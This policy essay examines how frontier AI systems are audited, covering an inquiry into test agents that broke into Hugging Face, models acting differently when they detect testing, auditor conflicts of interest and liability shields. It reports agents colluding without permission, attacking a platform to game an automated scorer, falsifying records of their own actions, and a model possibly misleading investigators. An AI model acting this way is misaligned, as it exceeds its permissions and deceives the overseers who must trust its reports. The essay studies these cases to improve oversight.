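In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms of their access. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, and joined the inquiry as a METR contractor. The three took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits to run its models.

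The researchers agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI set the dates that the inquiry could cover and requested one of the questions, about whether the design of the hacking tasks had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI initially gave the researchers two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. During the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit OpenAI supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300, and the researchers substantially revised their report. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have seen less than a quarter of these transcripts.

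They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them, to check that their evidence was reasonably complete. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board.

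In six days, the inquiry found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had communicated without permission, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer would grade their work, so that they could cheat it. Some agents had also learned to falsify the record of their own actions, whereas auditors usually worry that the company has altered its records. About 7% of the transcripts contained such falsifications. The researchers found only small, obvious experiments but could not rule out subtler ones.

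The transcripts often ran to millions of words, too many for the three researchers to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time. It also tended to accept the attacking agents' point of view, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

The agreed scope excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes were sufficient. An auditor deciding whether OpenAI had met a safety standard would need answers to most of these questions. The Decoder reported that METR had said before the inquiry that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months. The inquiry is encouraging evidence that capable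 outsiders can quickly reconstruct a complicated event when a developer cooperates, but it did not test whether they could assess the developer's safety practices.

### When a model recognises a test

Testers can normally use statistics to estimate an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves. If a model did something dangerous in 1% of runs, an auditor who made 300 independent runs would have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. If it is more careful when it detects a test, 300 clean runs may be weak evidence of how it behaves with customers.

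Transluce found some evidence of this in August 2026. Its researchers gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be, as Krywko reports. When the user seemed to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. The effects were small on average, so they do not show that existing audits have reached the wrong conclusions. They are worrying because they are becoming harder to detect. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said such recognition is no longer visible in newer models.

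Chiodo's answer is to sample how models behave when they don't detect that they are being observed, for instance by reviewing records of real use. Steinhardt objects that this cannot reveal new problems before they happen. For example, auditors would learn that a model helps with biological weapons only after it had done so. Auditors probably need both realistic tests, to find rare and severe dangers, and records of real use, to check whether the tests resemble it. Apollo's work at OpenAI partly combines the two, with tests designed to provoke subversion and a search for attempts during internal use.

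Even a model that doesn't recognise a test may behave differently elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. It is harder still when several agents work together, as they did in the Hugging Face incident, because testers have many more combinations to consider.

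### When the system changes after the audit

Dunmore retrained its model in June, but a developer can also alter a system's risks without changing the model. It might connect the model to a customer's email, relax a filter or rewrite the standing instructions. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". A certificate that names only the model would still appear valid after all of these changes.

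Their main remedy is to reassess the faster-changing parts of a developer more often. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as how managers make safety decisions, once or twice a year. Automated monitoring would check for small changes every day, in addition to the extra reviews after major events.

If Dunmore's certificate had carried the explicit conditions they recommend, one of them could have limited how long its model could work without supervision. The June retraining would have taken the model past that limit, so the certificate would have lapsed three months before the attack on the hospitals and stayed lapsed until an auditor had tested the new version.

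It is hard to decide which changes should trigger a review. If the trigger is too sensitive, the auditor will review trivial updates every week, and if it is too loose, the developer can make a dangerous change without a review. Financial auditors have working rules for how large an error must be to matter, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. Dunmore would also have to report its own changes unless automated monitoring detected them.

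### Continuous access and secure review

An auditor who stays inside the company can learn about changes as they happen. The United States already stations inspectors at nuclear power plants and large banks. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". OpenAI's first agreements offer much less access, and Transluce's visit lasts only six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce and OpenAI plan an eight-week follow-up with broader access in early 2027.

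Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law, warned in Krywko's article that evaluators who sit beside employees may come to think like them. Rotating evaluators so that none stays long would reduce that risk, although each replacement would need time to learn how the company operates.

Developers have a legitimate reason to limit access, because a leak could help a competitor or let criminals steal a model. Secure review on the developer's premises partly addresses this risk. The auditor works on monitored computers and takes no sensitive files out of the building, much as advisers do when one company considers buying another.

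Secrecy can also protect the auditor, because if Dunmore could see the test questions, it could train its model to pass the test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot involving Google DeepMind and AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage leads, in which Google could not see the evaluator's questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a similar technique, though only on small models not in commercial use. Keeping the questions secret could make test results much more trustworthy, but the auditor still has to check whether Dunmore has presented the right model for testing.

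### Too few qualified auditors

All these remedies require more work from a profession that is still very small. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 published system cards. Developers carried out 68% of them internally, and several developers often used the same outside evaluators.

Outside testers have started to raise more money. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, which builds tests for particular industries, grew from 8 employees to about 30 during the year and raised $40 million. Accenture, a much larger consulting firm, has agreed to place specialists from its AI business inside Anthropic.

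Experienced people are harder to find. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, according to CNBC, and that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the new money. Chiodo believes an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because auditors cannot properly audit work that none of them understands.

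Apollo's study took six people four months, or two years of one person's work, and covered only whether models subvert their developers' control. Six companies signed the White House accord, so one such study a year at each would occupy twelve people full-time. A full audit would also need specialists in biology, cyberattacks, information security and corporate governance, and if access were continuous, many of them would each work at only one company.

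Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could assemble specialists from several organisations and take responsibility for the whole audit, so that no single firm would need every skill. They also propose training university researchers, who already have many of the technical skills, and accrediting auditors by specialism. These measures could expand the supply of auditors within a few years, though perhaps not before the first Illinois audits in 2028. They warn that demanding more audits than qualified people can carry out encourages auditors to cut corners.

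## Whether auditors paid by the developer report what they find

Even if the lead auditor at Dunmore has the skill and access to find the failed test that managers hid, she still has to put it in her report. Dunmore chose her firm, pays its fee and will decide next year whether to hire it again. The Illinois act lets Dunmore pick a different auditor each time, provided the auditor is competent.

A rough calculation shows the pressure on her firm. Let *V* be the profit it expects from Dunmore in future years, and *d* the extra chance of losing Dunmore if the report is harsh. Let *q* be the chance that someone later exposes a false report, and *S* what the firm would then lose through lawsuits, penalties, its licence and its reputation. A firm that cared only about money would shade the report when

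*d* × *V* > *q* × *S*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that future work is worth $2 million to Dunmore and a harsh report raises the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. An honest harsh report then costs the firm an average of $1 million. If a false report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost $10 million, it costs an average of $500,000, so Dunmore loses less money by being lenient.

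Most auditors care about more than money and few would invent a test result, but they have many ways to be lenient without doing so. An auditor could decide that the failed test was immaterial, or accept Dunmore's argument that it was outside the scope. Desai, who runs an audit firm, gives the example of a developer that disputes a serious finding or pushes to narrow the scope, and says the evaluator must be able to stand behind the evidence.

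Competition can make this worse, because a careful audit costs more than a careless one and a client that only wants the certificate has no reason to pay the difference. In the commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

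The best evidence on this conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required auditors to have relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years, and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off an auditor that filed inaccurate reports.

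By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, much less than it cost to collect and analyse the samples, so some auditors were probably not taking them. The regulator asked for help, and *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year experiment that followed.

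The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need an audit from a private firm. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and randomly selected the other 233 for a reformed one, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
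3. Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys.

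| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | about 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings of airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors seem to have chosen figures just under the limit because these showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them, as the second and third rows show.

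Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed system. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones, and an accreditation scheme that only checked auditors' qualifications would probably have missed the problem.

Plants under the reform also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a 28% reduction. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limit the influence of a few plants with extremely high readings. The share of readings within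 the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by the way the regulator set penalties. It saved the harshest for extreme violations, so plants far above the limit gained most from cleaning up.

### What the experiment cannot settle

Every reformed plant received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. If auditors were re-checked but not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. If they were randomly assigned but paid less than an audit costs, they would still skip the measurements. If they were paid well but not re-checked, a plant could bribe its auditor.

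Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, although anything else that changed that January could have contributed. At plants under the old system, auditors also reported more accurately after the colleges had recently re-checked one of their clients in that group, which suggests that the fear of a re-check mattered by itself. Both findings are weaker evidence than the main results, which rest on random selection.

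Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries, and frontier AI differs in important ways. In their study, an engineering college could check an auditor's reading by putting the same instrument in the same chimney ten days later. A second auditor could likewise check whether Dunmore ran the twenty tests it had promised, or repeat them on a saved copy of the model. But if the two auditors disagreed about whether Dunmore's safeguards were adequate, there would be no true reading to compare their judgments with, so a regulator could hardly pay them for accuracy.

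Random assignment also works better in a large market. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. A regulator choosing at random from four qualified AI auditors would send a developer the same auditor as last time in a quarter of cases, and might send a biology specialist to assess cyber risk.

The plants' response depended on the regulator using its powers. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. A truthful report about Dunmore would have much less effect if the attorney general never acted on it.

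AI auditors may also be more honest to begin with. Many are nonprofits whose influence depends on their reputation, and their reports get far more public attention than a textile plant's sulphur dioxide readings. But a frontier developer can offer an auditor much more than a textile plant can. Nobody has yet re-checked a sample of frontier AI audits, so their rate of false reports is unknown.

The regulator evidently found the results persuasive. 3ie, a research funder that supported the study, later reported that Gujarat was changing its regulations to make audits independent.

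### Factories, websites and breast implants

Weaker evidence from other industries supports the same conclusion. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the brand did. They also reported fewer when one of them had visited the factory before, and when the team had less training or experience. The study did not randomly assign who paid, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways. The finding about repeat visits supports rotating individual auditors, although Gujarat's rotation rule was not enough to make audits honest.

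A lenient certifier can also attract untrustworthy clients. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman used automated tests for problems such as spam and unwanted software to compare certified sites with others. He classed 5.4% of the certified sites as untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest. He argued that untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal and that TRUSTe's checks were too light to keep them out. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised. If AI audits remained voluntary and easy to pass, as they could in California, a certificate might similarly appeal most to developers with something to hide.

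The certifier of the French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) failed to look for problems. PIP filled implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared, and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. The certifier, the German company TÜV Rheinland, was PIP's notified body, the role that the EU's AI Act now gives to assessors of some high-risk systems. TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, but never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

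Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV and argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15, 2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or read business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a product might not comply. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law, and the German courts rejected Schmitt's claim.

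A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV maintained that it was a victim of PIP's fraud. The rulings against it did not depend on finding that it had knowingly lied.

Under the rule in *Schmitt*, a certifier's duty to investigate begins only when it sees a warning sign, so it has an incentive not to look for one and thereby avoid both work and trouble with the client. EU law has since required unannounced audits of medical device makers at least once every five years. An AI developer's computing bills might be the equivalent of PIP's invoices. An auditor who compared Dunmore's bills with its list of training runs could notice a model Dunmore had left off, but only if someone required or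 paid her to ask for the bills.

Recent, unproven allegations about data security reports resemble the Gujarat findings. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal briefing that summarises reporting by the magazine *Inc.*, describes a whistleblower's claim that Delve, a compliance start-up, generated fraudulent audit reports and fabricated evidence of controls for hundreds of customers. Delve disputed parts of this, and the matter was unresolved when the briefing appeared. The briefing advises customers to be suspicious if dozens or hundreds of organisations all report zero incidents. Regulators could look for similar patterns across an auditor's clients, but they would need many more reports than the handful of frontier developers can produce.

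### Who pays AI evaluators, and who lets them in

Developers are still deciding how to pay the outsiders who assess them. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would pay directly for the Accenture specialists who would work inside the company, because the work was urgent, but that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to CNBC. METR and other nonprofits planned to use their own money for trials at Anthropic.

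Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom has an interest in such oversight because it promotes licensed IVOs and helped draft the FRONTIER Act.

Refusing the fee solves only part of the problem. METR took no payment for its inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, but it needed OpenAI's records and staff to do the work. Even an unpaid evaluator could lose access by writing a harsh report, which matters if its influence depends on seeing inside the leading developers. In the calculation at the start, *V* would be the value of future access.

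A dispute at OpenAI that autumn showed how sensitive these contacts can be. On 8 October Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had worked on safety there, published a letter about being dismissed the previous week. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation of the incident.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had done wrong. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang said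 the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denied retaliating. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It told NPR, in an article republished by KJZZ, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

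Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right about the motive, but contact with an evaluator seems to have been at least part of the dispute. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had acted over alleged sharing of confidential information with a safety organisation. OpenAI's statement that the violations "went beyond" such work is consistent with that. A developer has good reasons to control who shares its secrets with outsiders, and an employee who ignores the rules may deserve dismissal even if the recipient is an auditor.

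Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but it did not, and in November it named METR as one of its embedded assessors. The letter's most useful suggestion for future audits was that companies have well-defined internal procedures for working with outside experts. If Dunmore and its auditor agreed in writing what staff may disclose, and to whom, an engineer could answer the auditor's questions without having to guess whether she might be fired for it.

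### Comparing the safeguards

Legislators have mostly chosen the mildest remedies. The table arranges the options roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Safeguard | Where it appears | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on fees that depend on the result | Illinois act; FRONTIER Act compliance audits | The developer can still hire someone else next year |
| Ban on auditing one's own work, and a cooling-off period for staff | California's AB 1405 | The auditor's need for future fees |
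| Limit on consecutive years with one client | Gujarat's old system | A reputation for leniency still attracts new clients |
| Loss of licence or registration | FRONTIER Act; AB 1405; Gujarat's old system | Auditors whose false reports nobody detects |
| Random re-checks by someone else | Gujarat's reform | Judgements that have no true reading to compare with |
| Assignment by a regulator, with payment from a pool | Gujarat's reform | Mistakes or favouritism by the regulator |

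A ban on result-dependent fees prevents the most direct bribe, a bonus for a clean report. It does not affect *d* × *V*, because Dunmore can pay the same fee for a harsh report and then not renew the contract. The U.S. House of Representatives bill includes this ban for compliance audits but not in its section on IVOs. That section leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations, which must cover IVOs' funding and require IVOs to check the independence of their own staff and leaders.

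California's AB 1405 deals mainly with personal ties. According to Mondaq's summary, an auditor may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the client in the previous 12 months. A former Dunmore safety manager would have to wait a year before auditing Dunmore's safety programme. The 12-month rule does not cover an auditor who hopes for a job at Dunmore. US law places a one-year restriction on auditors of listed companies who move into a client's senior financial posts, and a similar rule would suit the AI industry, where developers can pay far more than nonprofits.

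The power to revoke licences makes *S* large, because losing a licence could ruin an auditor. Gujarat's regulator had such a power, and 29% of readings were still false, presumably because auditors thought they were unlikely to be caught. Revocation also becomes harder when auditors are scarce. If the country had three licensed IVOs, revoking one's licence might leave some developers with nobody to assess them, and the Under Secretary would know this when deciding whether to revoke it.

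Re-checks make detection more likely. With the earlier invented figures, raising *q* from 5% to 20% would raise the expected cost of a false report from $500,000 to $2 million, twice the cost of honesty. The FRONTIER Act leaves repeat assessments to the Under Secretary's discretion. Requiring a different IVO to repeat part of one in five assessments, chosen at random, would be much closer to what worked in Gujarat.

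Assignment addresses the source of the conflict by bringing *d* close to zero, since the auditor no longer loses the client by writing a harsh report. None of the American laws or bills discussed here requires it. Even under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would hire its own IVO, and the section on IVOs does not restrict when the developer may replace one. American legislators have long been cautious about such reforms. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the US securities regulator testified for compulsory rotation of audit firms in 2002, and Congress did not adopt it.

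A regulator that assigns auditors might choose badly, or favour auditors who never embarrass it. In a small market, it could reasonably exclude anyone with a conflict of interest or without the right expertise, then draw at random from those left. A levy on developers could pay for this. The FRONTIER Act would already have the Under Secretary collect registration fees from large developers, so the government would not need an entirely new way of charging them.

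### Liability, and immunity for licensed verifiers

Lawsuits are another possible check on auditors, although people outside the audit contract often find them hard to win. In *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue auditors for negligence after it relied on accounts they had carelessly approved. The court feared unlimited claims from strangers, but it allowed a claim for fraud. Courts have sometimes been more generous after physical injuries. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the magazine publisher whose seal of approval had persuaded her to buy them.

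The patients in Dunmore's case never saw the certificate, so they could not claim to have relied on it. They would have to argue that the auditor took on a task meant to protect people like them and did it carelessly. American courts accept that argument in some circumstances, but nobody has tested it against an auditor of frontier AI.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar lawsuits against a licensed IVO over losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused through wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the 2005 law that protects vaccine makers. An injured person would have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the IVO acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious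 risk so great that harm was highly probable.

Suppose Dunmore were very large, and its IVO carelessly tested the wrong version of the retrained model. The injured patients and the families of those who died would have no claim against the IVO. If the IVO had instead found the failed test and left it out to keep Dunmore as a client, the patients and families might have a claim. The proof would probably be in the IVO's internal documents, but they could not demand those until a judge had rejected the IVO's request to dismiss the case. The hospital group could not recover the cost of its ruined network from the IVO, even if the IVO had lied, because the exception does not cover property damage.

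The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its civil penalties apply to developers. An IVO that broke the rule could lose its licence. Federal prosecutors could presumably still charge it with lying to the government, since the immunity covers claims for loss.

There is a serious case for this protection. The bill's financial threshold for a catastrophe is $1 billion in damage, and the money METR recently raised, an exceptional amount for an evaluator, would cover only 7% of that. Insurers have no history to price the risk from, and a careful organisation might not apply for a licence if missing one danger could bankrupt it. If nobody applied, the duty to hire an IVO would never take effect.

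The threat of lawsuits may also deter less than it seems. An auditor with $5 million in assets can lose only $5 million, whether the damage is $10 million or $10 billion. An IVO would still risk its licence over a dangerous model unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, giving it a strong reason to report what it finds.

Still, immunity from lawsuits removes one reason for auditors to be careful, and other safeguards may depend on it. Suppose that lawsuits accounted for $6 million of the $10 million an auditor stood to lose in the earlier example. With immunity, an auditor caught making a false report would lose only $4 million. Even with a 20% chance of being caught, the expected cost of a false report would then be $800,000, and leniency would again be profitable.

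Congress could protect IVOs from ruin without going this far. It could cap an IVO's liability for carelessness at a few years' fees and require insurance up to the cap. Insurers could price this coverage more easily because their losses would be limited. Congress could also withdraw the protection entirely, including in claims for property damage, from an IVO that knowingly left a material finding out of its report. An IVO that hid Dunmore's failed test could then lose everything it had.

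## Whether a passed audit should shield a developer from liability

Suppose Dunmore's auditor is competent and honest, and the March certificate is correct. Dunmore still has to decide in June whether to test its retrained model again. The prospect of paying for a disaster is one reason to do so. A legislature that lets the certificate discharge Dunmore's duty weakens or removes that reason, in the hope of gaining something more valuable.

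### The case for a shield

The idea grew out of proposals to let private organisations do much of the regulating. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes two problems with current approaches. The first is a "technical deficit": legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal duties into technical requirements quickly enough. The second is a "democratic deficit": if governments leave the technical standards to industry, companies make choices about values that belong to elected bodies. In a regulatory market, the government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators, and each developer would have to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of reaching those outcomes.

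Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version. Governments would authorise several private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Developers that joined would be protected from tort claims over harm caused by users misusing their systems. The Dispatch described California's SB 813, in its early form, as the first bill to take up this idea. Ball's protection was narrower than the bill's original defence. Dunmore's victims could have argued that it did not apply because the agent attacked the hospitals without supervision, so no user had misused the model.

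Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, makes a similar case for IVOs. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes companies opting in to verification to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* summarises a panel at which Fathom proposed a rebuttable presumption that a verified company had met a heightened standard of care. Fathom's speaker gave clearer liability, eligibility for insurance and a market advantage as reasons for companies to seek verification. She compared the scheme to Underwriters Laboratories' safety certifications for electrical goods.

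These proposals rest on four arguments:

- Private specialists know more about frontier models than most officials do.
- They can change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law. Fathom (2026) quotes its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, as saying that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".
- Developers learn in advance what the law expects of them, whereas under negligence law they may learn it from a jury after a disaster.
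- Developers have a reason to volunteer for an audit that no law requires.

Expertise and speed are good reasons to use private examiners, but they don't require a shield. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, developers would have to buy regulation whether or not it protected them in court. The FRONTIER Act would also make examinations compulsory and would give developers no protection for passing, yet Fathom welcomed it as the most complete federal framework so far. The case for a shield therefore depends mainly on legal certainty and on the need to persuade developers to volunteer for audits.

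There is less need to attract volunteers for audits with a shield than there was in 2025. Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors from 2028. Several developers have also accepted some outside examination without legal protection, and NPR reports that the companies that signed the White House accord pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A shield might still persuade a developer to give auditors deeper access than it otherwise would, such as by letting them look at any training run.

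Insurance is harder to use as an argument for a shield. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks, and that independent verification would let an insurance market emerge. That seems plausible, but insurers sell protection against claims, so a developer with immunity would have little to insure. A developer that remained liable might have to satisfy its insurer months after satisfying its auditor.

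### What Shavell's comparison says about frontier AI

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives a widely used way to choose between the two. Liability makes a company pay after it causes harm, which gives it a reason to take care beforehand. Regulation sets requirements in advance. Shavell compared them on four points, some of which favour liability for frontier AI and others regulation.

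- **Knowledge.** Liability works better when the company knows more than the regulator about its risks and the cost of reducing them. Dunmore knows far more about its June retraining than any official does.
- **Ability to pay.** Liability works badly when the harm could exceed the company's assets, because the company ignores any loss it could never pay. This favours regulation of catastrophic risk.
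- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Regulation works better when victims may never identify who harmed them or prove how. People who suffered from a weapon that someone designed with a model's help might not be able to trace it back to the model.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts spend money only when someone sues, while regulators must inspect everyone. With so few frontier developers, this matters less than it would for restaurants or cars.

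Shavell concluded that society often does best by using both regulation and liability, and that complying with regulation should not automatically release a company from liability. A single requirement for all companies cannot fit the risks of each. If meeting it ended all liability, even an unusually dangerous company would have no financial reason to do more.

### Would Dunmore retest the model?

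Suppose, with invented figures, that a disaster would cost $1 billion and has a 5% chance of happening each year without special precautions. Meeting the recognised standard costs Dunmore $10 million a year and cuts the chance to 2%. Retesting every retrained model, which the standard does not require, costs another $5 million and cuts the chance to 1%.

| Dunmore's precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Total |
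|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $50 million | $50 million |
| Meets the standard | $10 million | 2% | $20 million | $30 million |
| Meets the standard and retests | $15 million | 1% | $10 million | $25 million |

The total is lowest if Dunmore meets the standard and retests. Whether it retests depends on how much of the expected harm it would have to pay for.

Under full liability, Dunmore pays whenever a disaster happens. Retesting costs $5 million and saves it $10 million in expected compensation, so it retests. Under immunity, Dunmore pays nothing once it holds the certificate, so retesting would cost $5 million and save nothing.

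A rebuttable presumption falls in between. Let *q* be the probability that plaintiffs overcome it. Retesting then saves Dunmore *q* × $10 million, which exceeds the $5 million cost only if *q* is greater than one half. If plaintiffs overcome the presumption in three cases out of ten, retesting would save Dunmore $3 million, less than it costs, so Dunmore would prefer not to retest.

Now suppose there is no shield, but Dunmore can pay at most $400 million before it goes bankrupt. Retesting cuts the chance of losing that money by one percentage point, which is worth only $4 million, so Dunmore doesn't retest. Meeting the standard cuts the chance by three points, which is worth $12 million. This is still more than the $10 million cost, so Dunmore meets the standard.

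| Legal position | Saved by meeting the standard (cost $10 million) | Saved by also retesting (cost $5 million) | Does Dunmore retest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, and Dunmore can pay $1 billion | $30 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Presumption for certified developers | $50 million − *q* × $20 million | *q* × $10 million | Only if *q* is more than one half |
| Immunity for certified developers | $50 million | $0 | No |
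| Full liability, but Dunmore can pay only $400 million | $12 million | $4 million | No |

With immunity, meeting the standard saves Dunmore $50 million instead of $30 million. A shield therefore gives a developer more reason to meet the standard but less reason to go beyond it. That trade-off might be worthwhile for a company that would otherwise ignore the standard. If the standard cost $15 million and Dunmore could pay only $400 million, Dunmore would not comply under liability alone, because compliance would save it only $12 million. Immunity would raise the saving to $20 million, and Dunmore would comply. A law that made the standard compulsory could achieve the same result without taking away the victims' claims.

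A company with few assets also loses less incentive to retest when it gains a shield. Dunmore, with $400 million, would not have retested anyway, because in this example full liability gives a developer a reason to retest only if it can pay more than $500 million. The same arithmetic applies to a statute that caps damages for certified developers instead of granting immunity. A $600 million cap would preserve the reason to retest, since 1% of $600 million is $6 million, but a $300 million cap would not.

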